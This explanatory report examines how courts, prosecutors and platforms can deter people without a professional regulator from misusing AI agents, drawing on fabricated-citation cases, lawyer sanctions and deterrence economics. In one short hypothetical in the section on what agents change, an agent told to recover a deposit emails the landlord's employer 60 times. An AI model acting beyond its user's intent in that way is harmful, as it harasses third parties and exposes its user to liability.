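# Deterring Misuse of AI Agents by People Outside Any Professional Regulator

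## Who the unregulated users are and what deterrence requires

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, filing forms or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Its user is the person who sets it to work and on whose behalf it acts. Some users are licensed professionals, such as lawyers or doctors, whose regulator can suspend or remove their right to practise if they misuse the agent. Most users have no such regulator.

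No professional regulator can discipline these users, but courts can fine them, make them pay the other side's costs or limit what they may file. Prosecutors can charge them. AI companies and online platforms can warn them, suspend them or close their accounts, and designers of tools and websites can add checks, delays or fees that slow misuse down. Ordinary people have not had agents for long, so much of the evidence on whether these measures stop people from repeating the misuse comes from court documents that people drafted with AI chatbots and from older kinds of online abuse.

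One familiar harm is flooding a court or public body with documents. In November 2026 a Florida appeal court dealt with a disbarred lawyer who had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated (Hill, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, 2026). He had already lost his licence, so his former profession had no further power over him. A month earlier, Judge Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned litigants that courts cannot give irrelevant AI filings an unlimited hearing (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026).

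Harassment is another form of misuse. Federal prosecutors in the United States charged a New York man with cyberstalking a Georgia college student over several months, allegedly using fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images (WSB-TV, *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student*, 2026). An agent could do most of the labour in such a campaign by opening the accounts, writing the messages and posting them on a schedule.

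A scam works in much the same way. A user might give an agent a single instruction to contact several hundred people selling furniture online, keep each conversation going with a plausible story, and send a link to a fake payment page.

### The uninformed, the careless and the deliberate

People who misuse an agent differ in what they know and want, so a measure that deters one person may have no effect on another.

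Uninformed users do not know that the tool can go wrong, or do not know the rule, so an explanation may be all they need. A typical case is a self-represented litigant (someone without a lawyer) who files a fabricated citation (a reference to a nonexistent court decision or quotation) supplied by a chatbot. One such plaintiff, Brownfield, asked a US district judge to cancel a fine, arguing that precedent gives more leniency to people without legal training. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* places the case among more than a dozen employment suits in which judges had recently warned or penalised plaintiffs over AI-generated briefs.

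The careless user has had the explanation but still doesn't check. This person doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but checking takes an evening. A modest but likely penalty can change this behavior, and so can a tool that makes checking easier. The deliberate user, such as a harasser or scammer, wants the harm itself or what they gain from it. Explanations won't deter these users, who will also try to avoid detection. The remaining options are to make the misuse unprofitable or to take away the means.

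A first offence often does not show which kind of user committed it. Kimmel, another self-represented litigant, filed 29 false citations. The judge found that he had failed to make a reasonable inquiry and fined him $100 for each citation (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). That finding fits either someone who did not know that chatbots invent cases or someone who knew and did not check. His next filing would make it clearer which he was, which is one reason to record warnings even where they carry no penalty.

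Nobody has counted how many users fall into each group. The closest evidence comes from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which examined complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts and flagged those with the stylistic marks of AI drafting. Among freely drafted complaints filed after the release of ChatGPT, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from people making their first appearance in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the rest. That counts against the idea that AI-drafted lawsuits come mainly from serial litigants. It is weak evidence on misuse, though, because drafting a complaint with AI is not an offence, and "first appearance" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in two categories of federal case.

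### When misuse pays

The standard model of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, treats an offence as a gamble. A person gains G from the act, faces a probability p of detection and punishment, and suffers a penalty S if that happens. Misuse pays when

G > p × S.

A harasser may gain a victim's distress rather than money, and a litigant with a grudge may gain by running up the opponent's legal bill. A penalty can work through this inequality to deter the person who receives it, which is called specific deterrence, and others who learn of it, which is called general deterrence. The US federal rule that the judge applied to Kimmel covers both, since it limits a sanction to what is enough to deter repetition of the conduct or similar conduct by others in a similar position.

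S is the penalty the person actually suffers, which can be far below F, the sum ordered. If A is the value of what can be taken from the person, S is the smaller of F and A. A person is judgment-proof when he has too little money or property to cover a financial order. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has.

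Shavell mainly studied how much care people take. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a person must pay for any harm he causes, however careful he was. If his assets y are less than L and he is indifferent to risk, he minimises x + p(x)y instead, so he takes too little care, and none if y is small enough. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if his care fell short of the proper standard. Proper care then removes his liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely, so some people with assets below L still take full care. For people of modest means who use AI tools, this favours rules that let off users who checked.

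Insurance alone does not fill the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne, so he may reasonably choose not to buy it. The law can require cover, or a minimum level of assets, before a person takes up a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve incentives but may also shut out people with few assets who ought to be free to take part. Applied to a general-purpose tool, they would shut out many such people.

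As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an act of misuse brings in $500, the chance of detection is 10%, and a court orders payment of $3,000 if the misuse is detected. The professional in the last row can pay the order and, once caught, also faces a 1-in-50 chance of losing a licence worth $300,000.

| Person (invented figures) | Loss if caught | Expected cost | Does a $500 gain still pay? |
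|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent unregulated user | $3,000 | $300 | Yes |
| Unregulated user with $400 to take | $400 | $40 | Yes |
| Solvent licensed professional | $3,000, plus a 1-in-50 chance of losing $300,000 | $900 | No |

The professional's figure is 10% of $9,000, the sum of $3,000 and $6,000 (one-fiftieth of $300,000). Two-thirds of the deterrent therefore comes from the $300,000 sanction, which is imposed for only one offence in 500. A court could deter the solvent unregulated user by ordering payment of more than $5,000, or investigators could do so by raising the chance of detection above about 17%. Neither change would deter the person with $400, who would lose less than the $500 gain even if detection were certain and the order were larger.

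Low detection and inability to pay need different remedies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and argue for keeping them apart. A bigger fine can make up for a low chance of detection if the offender can pay it. If he cannot, only a nonmonetary penalty will deter him.

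### Certainty, severity and speed

Research on crime has found that people do not respond equally to a doubled chance of detection and a doubled penalty, although the simple formula treats the two as equivalent. Criminologists distinguish the certainty of punishment (how likely it is), its severity (how bad it is) and its speed (how soon it follows the offence). Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence*, concludes that certainty matters much more than severity, and more precisely that the deterrent effect comes from the certainty of being caught.

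Nagin bases his case against severity on a few studies he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme that moved gun offenders into federal courts with much longer sentences had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending did not drop measurably when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one. Nagin notes that the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. These results suggest that the first increment of punishment deters a good deal, while adding to an already heavy punishment deters little more.

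In the study closest to the problem of AI misuse, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski randomly assigned people with unpaid court-ordered fines to different methods of enforcement. They found that an imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin takes this as support for the view that certainty of punishment deters, provided the punishment is unpleasant. The study also shows that people who look judgment-proof on paper can sometimes pay.

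Reviewers agree less about speed. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is more cautious. He says researchers have studied speed far less than the other two, partly because it is hard to measure, and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with. He makes an exception for fines, because anyone who owes money gains by paying later. Slow collection therefore weakens fines, the penalties that unregulated users are most likely to face.

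There are two reasons for caution in carrying this over. First, most of the evidence for certainty concerns general deterrence, whereas preventing repeated misuse depends on specific deterrence, which has a poor record. Nagin and two colleagues found that prison, compared with sanctions outside prison, had no effect on reoffending or made it slightly worse, and the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, reports no evidence that prison "chastens" people. Few people who misuse an AI tool go to prison, so the finding is weak evidence about fines or account bans, but it does remove any presumption that punishment teaches a lesson. Second, being caught deters people partly through informal consequences, such as the censure of family and friends and the loss of standing at work. A person acting through an agent and a throwaway account may be caught and lose the account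 without anyone he knows hearing of it.

The chance of a penalty for AI misuse is unknown even in the courts, where the records are best. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database in which at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States had received monetary sanctions over AI use since the second half of 2023. Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 6,423 new self-represented federal cases every quarter after ChatGPT's release. The comparison suggests that monetary sanctions are rare, but it does not give the probability of a penalty, p, because most of those cases contain no misuse and nobody knows how many do. An analysis in Law360 Canada of 111 decisions involving fictitious cases, 87 of them traceable to self-represented litigants, also leaves the total amount of misuse unknown, because it omits citations that neither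 the judge nor the opponent caught.

### What agents change

An agent's first effect is to reduce the effort needed to act. A 40-page complaint used to take its author several weekends, and that effort deterred people without any court action. Once the effort is gone, acts become worth trying even when the gain is very small.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the self-represented share of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, after holding steady at about 11% for two decades. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots existed. Shah and Levy call these findings descriptive because everyone gained access to the tools at once, leaving no comparison group. The increase in filings also doesn't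 establish that misuse has increased. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests, based on the same paper, that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer.

In the deterrence model, repeating an act makes detection more likely, but it can also increase the gain without increasing the penalty. Suppose an agent commits the act in the earlier invented example ten times, with a 10% chance of detection each time. The chance of at least one detection rises to about 65%. But the gain rises to $5,000, while the person with $400 still has only $400 to lose. Once an order has taken that, further acts carry no further financial penalty. A similar problem arises with a solvent user if the court makes one order for the whole batch, because the gain grows with the number of acts and the penalty does not.

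The user may also not have foreseen the act. Someone who tells an agent to "get my deposit back" may find that it has sent the landlord's employer 60 emails. A penalty can influence only a person's decisions, so here it has to attach to the decisions to start the agent, word the instruction loosely and leave it running. Participants in the workshop behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) saw strain on the parts of tort law that depend on foreseeability and the "reasonable person". They saw value in assigning responsibility in advance, for instance through strict liability for each stage from configuring the model to deploying the agent. That could work well for companies, but for users with few assets, Shavell's result favours a negligence standard that spells out what proper supervision of an agent involves. Neither standard helps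 when nobody can trace the agent to a person, a problem the participants also raised.

### Why repetition might fall

Suppose a court or company penalises a hundred users and only ten are caught again within a year. The repeat rate, the share of people caught once who are caught again within a stated period, is 10%. At least four explanations could account for that figure.

Recorded misuse may fall after a penalty for four reasons. The first is deterrence, where users weigh the penalty and decide not to try again. The second is incapacitation, where users can no longer repeat the act, whether or not they want to. For example, the Florida court ordered the clerk to reject the man's future filings unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. If his filings stop, that won't show whether he was deterred. The third is learning, where an uninformed user finds out that chatbots invent cases and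 starts checking, as he would have done without a fine. The fourth is displacement, where users move to another service and continue the misuse there without being counted.

Nagin faults early studies of crime, from the 1960s and 1970s, for confusing deterrence with incapacitation. A state that imprisons more people may have less crime because others fear prison, or simply because the likely offenders are in prison.

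Better data can show whether a fall in misuse comes from incapacitation, learning, deterrence or displacement. If it comes from incapacitation, misuse should return when the restriction ends. If people have learned, the improvement should last, appear even where nobody is checking, and follow an explanation alone about as often as an explanation with a fine. If they are deterred, their behavior should vary with the chance of detection, so the same person should behave better in a court that checks citations than in one that doesn't. To find displacement, researchers have to count misuse in courts and among victims, because a company that sees only its own accounts will record a user who moves to another service as a success. The cleanest test would randomly assign first-time offenders to an explanation, an explanation with a penalty, or a temporary restriction, then follow them across services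 for a fixed period. The fine-payment trial shows that courts can run such experiments.

Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* says that US courts have no centralised reporting of AI-related sanctions, so nobody can tell whether larger sanctions deter misuse. It proposes that the judiciary publish aggregate figures. These would help with general deterrence, but calculating a repeat rate also requires a record that links each sanction to a person, so that someone who returns in another court, or under another account, counts as the same offender.

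## What a professional licence adds

Professional registers come closer than most records to showing how often the same person reoffends, because a lawyer practises under one name and a regulator can attach each finding against them to it. Courts have caught several hundred lawyers filing fabricated citations since 2023, enough cases to ask whether the threat of losing a licence deters misconduct.

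### The consequences for lawyers

England's leading judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A trainee barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against a London council and cited five cases that do not exist. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, she wrote a reply for her client's law centre to send, which mentioned "cosmetic errors" but offered no explanation. A judge later rejected the account she gave in court, ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and referred the matter to their regulators.

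The £2,000 payments were made under wasted costs orders, which require a lawyer, rather than the client, to pay costs that the lawyer's conduct caused. Before making an order, the court must give the lawyer a chance to respond. It must also find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused another party unnecessary costs, and that an order is just in the circumstances.

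Two senior judges then took up the case and set out how a court can respond when a lawyer puts false material before it.

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Always available, but rarely enough alone |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary cost |
| Striking out the case | Depends on the facts; a court has done it where fake citations abused its process |
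| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites false cases |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | Deliberate interference with justice, in the worst cases; maximum sentence of life |

How a court responds depends partly on whether the lawyer gives an immediate, full and truthful explanation. The judges found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided against them because she was very junior, there were open questions about her supervision, and her regulator was already due to investigate. They referred her to the regulator again and warned other lawyers not to treat the decision as a precedent.

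A second case, which the judges heard alongside hers, shows how a licence moves responsibility from a client to his solicitor. A businessman claiming £89.4 million had researched the law himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results before the court unchecked. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. The client apologised, and the judges took no action against him because their concern was with the lawyers. They referred the solicitor, who had already reported himself, to the regulator. Without a solicitor, nobody would have had the job of checking the client's work.

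Unregulated users have no real equivalent of self-reporting. The judge who made the wasted costs orders said the barrister should have reported herself. Another barrister did so in March 2026 after citing AI-invented authorities in the High Court, according to Inner Temple Library's *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* (2026).

The fullest account of a suspension in the United States is *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two California immigration lawyers were responsible for an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The government's lawyers did not point them out. One of the two immigration lawyers found the errors while preparing for the oral hearing, and the firm filed a correction attributing them to typing mistakes. At the hearing he denied three times that anyone had used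 AI, then conceded that it was possible. Graduates without a licence had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them. The judges then found invented cases in two of the firm's other pending briefs, including one that had also appeared in the first brief.

The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It told them to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the presiding judge in every pending case. For two years, everyone at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing. The court also sent the order to the State Bar of California, which controls their licences. It said the penalties were severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour, and that an early admission might have led to a lighter penalty.

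The judges reasoned that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false document, whoever or whatever drafted it, and they did not punish the use of AI itself. The same reasoning would cover a lawyer who leaves an AI agent to research and file a brief overnight. A supervisor can also be responsible. In April 2026 a federal judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes this basis for a fine as apparently rare.

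Other courts have excluded lawyers from cases without affecting their licences. The law firm Steptoe reports that after both sides in a Mississippi fee dispute filed invented citations, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from that federal district for two years. In a Massachusetts insurance case, a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over three filings (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). Regulators have also begun to act. The Daily Journal reports that one lawyer faces six disciplinary counts in California for allegedly citing a single nonexistent case and falsely certifying that he had checked it.

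The effects on work and insurance are harder to measure. English solicitors' firms must carry professional indemnity insurance, and insurers commonly ask about disciplinary findings when they set a premium. Clients who receive a copy of a suspension order may leave. The solicitor in the £89.4 million case withdrew from all litigation. But an employer's disapproval probably matters less here than in most professions, because a lawyer who works alone has no employer to dismiss him. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small.

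### The licence as a bond

Economists might describe what these lawyers stand to lose as a bond. In 1974 Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how to keep police officers and other enforcers honest when bribes are tempting and detection is uncertain. They proposed that each recruit post a bond, collect the income from it while employed, and get it back at retirement. Anyone dismissed for corruption would forfeit it.

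A licence can work as a bond even though nobody pays a deposit. Licensing restricts entry to a profession, which tends to raise earnings, and years of training may have little value outside it. Suppose a lawyer earns w dollars a year more than in the next best job and has T years of work left. At a discount rate r, the licence is worth

V = w × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r.

With an invented premium of $24,000 a year, 20 years left and a discount rate of 5%, the value of the licence, V, is about $300,000, as in the earlier example of the $500 gain. For the same lawyer two years from retirement, it is about $45,000. If the chance of losing the licence once caught stays at 1 in 50, the expected cost of misuse drops from $900 to about $390, and the $500 gain is worth taking again. The threat of losing a licence therefore deters misuse least among people who are about to leave the profession.

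The model also shows why a suspension can outweigh a fine. On the same figures, six months without the premium costs the lawyer $12,000, nearly five times the $2,500 fine that the Ninth Circuit imposed.

The great advantage of a professional licence is that a tribunal can take it away even from someone who has no money. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) was the first case before England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal on a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Kumar, a foreign-qualified lawyer on the English register, was defending himself against a charge based on his criminal conviction for employing someone with no right to work. His written defence contained false citations and misdescribed real cases. The regulator accepted that he could not pay its legal costs and did not ask for them, but the tribunal still removed him from the register. It would have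 removed him for the AI misuse alone.

Even so, the threat had not stopped him. On 8 April 2026 the regulator's lawyers pointed out the errors and directed him to the Ayinde judgment. The next day he sent a reply he had drafted with AI, which contained more false material. Kumar was not working as a lawyer, and he told the tribunal that he had considered himself a member of the public. He was earning little or no income from his registration, although he hoped to qualify as a solicitor, and he was already at risk of losing it over the conviction. A person who already expects to lose a licence has little more to fear from the regulator if they offend again.

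The Ayinde judgment describes a struck-off solicitor who, like the disbarred lawyer in Florida, had no licence left to lose. He cited 25 nonexistent cases in an appeal against his striking off. The judge threw out his grounds of appeal, as a judge could also have done to someone who had never been a lawyer.

How strongly a licence deters a practising lawyer depends largely on how often misconduct puts it at risk. In one October 2026 count of US cases, 116 of 587 entries involving lawyers, or about 20%, recorded a professional sanction. This category covers more than loss of the right to practise, and includes court referrals that may lead to no discipline. The count may also miss some later discipline, since a regulator usually decides months after the court.

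### What the case counts can show

The count draws on a public database kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which a party's AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed.

The database grew from 116 cases in late May 2025, according to the programmer Willison (2025), to 979 by late January 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal AI vendor, reported that the database held 2,184 cases by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The table compares all US entries, which Langham (2026) took from the database in July, with the October count of US entries involving lawyers.

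| Year of decision | All US entries, at 27 July 2026 | US entries involving lawyers, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

The October count also had 885 entries for self-represented litigants, about 60% of the total for the two groups. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives almost the same split for June. In Britain, self-represented litigants make up a larger share. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64 of 100 entries as litigants in person (the English term for self-represented litigants), 18 as lawyers or law firms, and 18 as mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents. It also counts lawyers who represent themselves as litigants in person, so a case like Kumar's would not add to the total for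 lawyers.

These figures can't show how much more careful licensing makes lawyers. Self-represented litigants account for 60% of the entries, while Shah and Levy found that they bring about 17% of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. But the database also covers state courts, criminal cases and appeals, and lawyers and self-represented litigants may use AI at different rates. Lawyers also have legal training and paid research services, either of which could reduce false citations even if no regulator existed. Lee warns that his figures do not establish comparative rates of error or misconduct.

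The rate of AI hallucinations in legal filings is hard to estimate because the obvious denominators are poor. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so incidents then in the database, and gets one documented incident per 41,000 cases. Most of those cases may have involved no AI at all, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that some bad citations go unnoticed. A better denominator would be the number of filings drafted with AI. Stanford researchers have produced a partial estimate for two California counties, where more than a third of this year's civil suits outside debt collection show signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. But that figure includes people with and without lawyers, and signs of AI in a complaint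 do not show whether anyone checked it.

Detection has changed too. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, so he had to find the 2023 and 2024 cases after the fact. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and some use software to check citations, but they still miss some fake ones. The government's lawyers missed two in the Ninth Circuit case. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court had not determined whether a self-represented plaintiff's brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's checking program found at least two instances.

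The latest figures, however, show a decline. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The weekly rate fell from about 29 in the third quarter to about 15 in the fourth, although decisions that reach Charlotin late will narrow the gap. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. The decline began before the Ninth Circuit and Mississippi orders of June 2026, so those orders cannot have started it.

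Some of the apparent improvement may reflect a change in the type of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the errors are now often false quotations and misstatements of real cases. Anyone can discover that a case does not exist by searching for its name, but finding these newer errors requires reading the case, so the opponent is more likely to miss them and the database is more likely to omit them.

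### Have sanctions failed to deter lawyers?

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers from filing invented citations. It concerns Rule 11, the federal rule that requires anyone who signs a court paper to make a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. A judge fined Kimmel, the self-represented litigant with 29 false citations, under the same rule. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge used it to sanction lawyers who had filed cases invented by ChatGPT. The judge meant the penalty to deter others, and the decision received wide publicity, but Rodriguez points out that the number of such filings then rose sharply. Courts fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500, and judges treated similar conduct very differently.

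The growth in cases cannot support that conclusion. The number of lawyers caught depends on how many use AI, how often they file its output unchecked, and how often someone notices. US entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If, to use invented figures, lawyers' use of AI had grown fourfold and the chance of detection fivefold, cases would have risen twentyfold with no change in how often lawyers filed unchecked output. A fifteenfold rise would then mean that they filed it a quarter less often, perhaps because sanctions were working.

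Rodriguez gives part of the reason to take this possibility seriously, citing a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms said they used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. Nobody has matching figures for detection or for unchecked filings, so carelessness could have risen or fallen. For the same reason, the fall in cases during 2026 does not show that sanctions worked.

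The figures do show that deterrence is incomplete. Three years after *Mata*, probably few lawyers are unaware that AI tools invent cases, yet courts caught more lawyers citing invented cases in roughly the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Willison had hoped that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but by May 2025 he called that hope naive.

Rodriguez's argument about incentives is stronger and does not depend on the count. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour saves three hours, or $1,200, by not checking a brief. A $250 fine could not deter that even if detection were certain, and a $7,500 fine would do so only if the chance of detection were above 16%. The risk to the lawyer's licence and reputation strengthens the deterrent, but only if courts make referrals often enough for lawyers to expect them.

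One of the article's proposed reforms would raise the expected penalty without raising any fine. Under Rule 11's "safe harbor," an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A lawyer whose opponent spots a fake case can therefore withdraw it and avoid sanctions on that opponent's motion. Rodriguez would remove this protection for invented authorities. The drawback is that the safe harbor also encourages lawyers to correct mistakes promptly, which the Ninth Circuit wanted more of. A court could keep that incentive by imposing a smaller penalty on lawyers who admit the error at once.

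Rodriguez would also clarify what counts as a reasonable inquiry into AI output, drop the bad-faith requirement when a judge raises the issue without a motion, and give judges more freedom to compensate the other side. A clear standard would especially help careless lawyers, who could no longer tell themselves that a quick look was enough.

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by checking every citation in a random sample of lawyers' filings from each year. This would show the share of filings with false citations, including those nobody challenged. Researchers could then compare courts that began making regular referrals with similar courts that did not, to help separate the effect of sanctions from that of better AI models.

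### Lawyers who do it again

Several lawyers have filed more fake citations after someone caught the first ones. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opponent found six nonexistent cases in a lawyer's opening brief. The lawyer responded by calling them citation or formatting errors and citing more fakes. In a later brief, the lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited more fake cases, bringing the total to 23. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, June 2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more.

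These lawyers, like Kumar, repeated the misuse after a warning but before any penalty. Their cases show that being caught is sometimes not enough to stop misuse, but provide little evidence about the effect of a fine or suspension. The lawyers seem more careless than calculating, because anyone weighing the odds would expect the opponent to read a corrected brief closely. More likely, they used the same tool to correct the brief and again did not check its output.

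Another difficulty is that, even in a licensed profession, an incident can stay off the regulator's record when a judge deals with it informally. A week after the hearing at which a judge ordered the barrister in Ayinde to pay £2,000, a county court dealt with another case in which her documents cited nonexistent authorities. The judgment does not give the date she drafted them, so she may have done so before the penalty. The county court judge accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and made no referral. The High Court learned of the incident because she disclosed it.

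No one has calculated how often lawyers sanctioned over fabricated citations reoffend. Researchers could do this fairly easily by tracking the lawyers in the database through two years of later filings. They would need to account for suspensions and for how closely courts watch lawyers with a known history.

In a 2007 study of US medical board records, Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred found that doctors disciplined in one period were much more likely than other doctors to be disciplined in the next. Marie Bismark and colleagues examined almost 19,000 patient complaints in a 2013 Australian study. A doctor who received a third complaint had a 38% chance of another within a year, and 3% of doctors accounted for 49% of all complaints. Complaints are not findings of misconduct, and some specialties attract more of them than others.

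Many people who keep their licences after a warning or sanction get into trouble again, although they have a career to lose. Discipline may still have an effect, because the doctors a board disciplines were probably at higher risk to begin with and might have done worse without it.

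## Costs orders and fines against people without lawyers

When a self-represented litigant cites invented cases, the judge cannot report them to a professional regulator and often orders them to pay money instead. A costs order makes the litigant pay some or all of the opponent's legal expenses. The amount depends on how much work the misuse caused, and the opponent usually has to pursue the payment. A fine goes to the court, which is responsible for collecting it, and the judge chooses the amount.

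### From false citation to bill

In England and Wales, the power to award costs comes from Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern most civil cases. By default, the loser pays the winner's costs, but the judge can depart from this after considering how both sides behaved, including whether it was reasonable to pursue a particular point. A litigant who cites cases that don't exist may therefore have to pay for the hours the other side's lawyers spent looking for them, even if the litigant wins overall.

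For worse conduct, the judge can assess costs on the "indemnity basis", which means they need not be proportionate to the case and the recipient gets the benefit of any doubt about whether an expense was reasonable. On the standard basis, costs must be proportionate and the payer gets the benefit of the doubt. Both sides can argue about costs before the judge decides. The judge then fixes the sum or leaves it to a specialist costs judge, and payment is normally due within 14 days.

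Courts can also award costs to litigants who use AI carefully. Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reports that a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had paid for a subscription to an AI legal research tool.

The loser-pays rule can weaken the deterrent effect of fines. If a claimant has £15,000 in savings and expects to lose and owe £40,000 in costs, another £3,000 for fake citations makes no difference to him, because the costs order could already take everything he has. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a sanction for AI misuse is more often a new liability.

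US federal judges mostly rely on Rule 11, which requires a reasonable inquiry before anyone signs a court paper. The opponent can ask for sanctions after giving the litigant 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. The judge can also issue an order to show cause, which tells the litigant to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The judge then decides whether the litigant broke the rule and sets any penalty. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 advised judges to consider how large a penalty would be needed to deter that particular person, given their finances.

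Under Rule 11, a judge can award legal fees to the opponent only if the opponent asked for sanctions. Judges can also punish bad faith in litigation under their inherent power, which does not depend on any rule or statute.

In one respect, Rule 11 is harder on people without lawyers. A judge cannot impose a monetary penalty on a represented client for baseless legal arguments, because those are the lawyer's responsibility. Someone who represents herself signs her own papers and bears the penalty.

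Many British disputes go to tribunals, where the loser-pays rule generally does not apply. An employment tribunal can award costs only in limited circumstances, such as when a party behaved unreasonably or had no reasonable prospect of success, and it may consider the person's ability to pay. *"Vindictive" solicitor ordered to pay costs of failed claim* (Rose, 2026) reports that one tribunal used this power against a solicitor over the way he pursued a failed claim against his former employer. The First-tier Tribunal, which mainly hears appeals against decisions by public bodies, has similar limits in most of its work and cannot award costs in benefit appeals.

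These limits matter because much of the known misuse happens where they apply. Of the 100 British entries that Lee classified, 24 came from the Employment Tribunal and 21 from the First-tier Tribunal. English courts also rarely award costs in disputes about children. The Law Gazette describes parents in these disputes who cannot afford a lawyer, and Facebook divorce groups where people advise each other to save money by using AI.

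### After the first warning

A federal judge in Michigan fined Kimmel, who was representing himself in a suit brought by a tax company, $100 for each of 29 false citations. The judge had first warned him, on 29 August 2025, to verify his citations in future. By 19 November his newer filings had cited dozens of misrepresented or fake cases, and the judge ordered him to explain himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* reproduces much of the decision.

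Kimmel answered five days later. He blamed editing errors and summaries he had found through search engines, denied that the false citations came from AI, and said he had no time to go through every mistake. His explanation also contained misleading citations. The judge did not believe his denial but said the source of the false citations made no difference to whether he had broken Rule 11. Making up the cases himself would suggest an intention to mislead, which is worse than carelessness.

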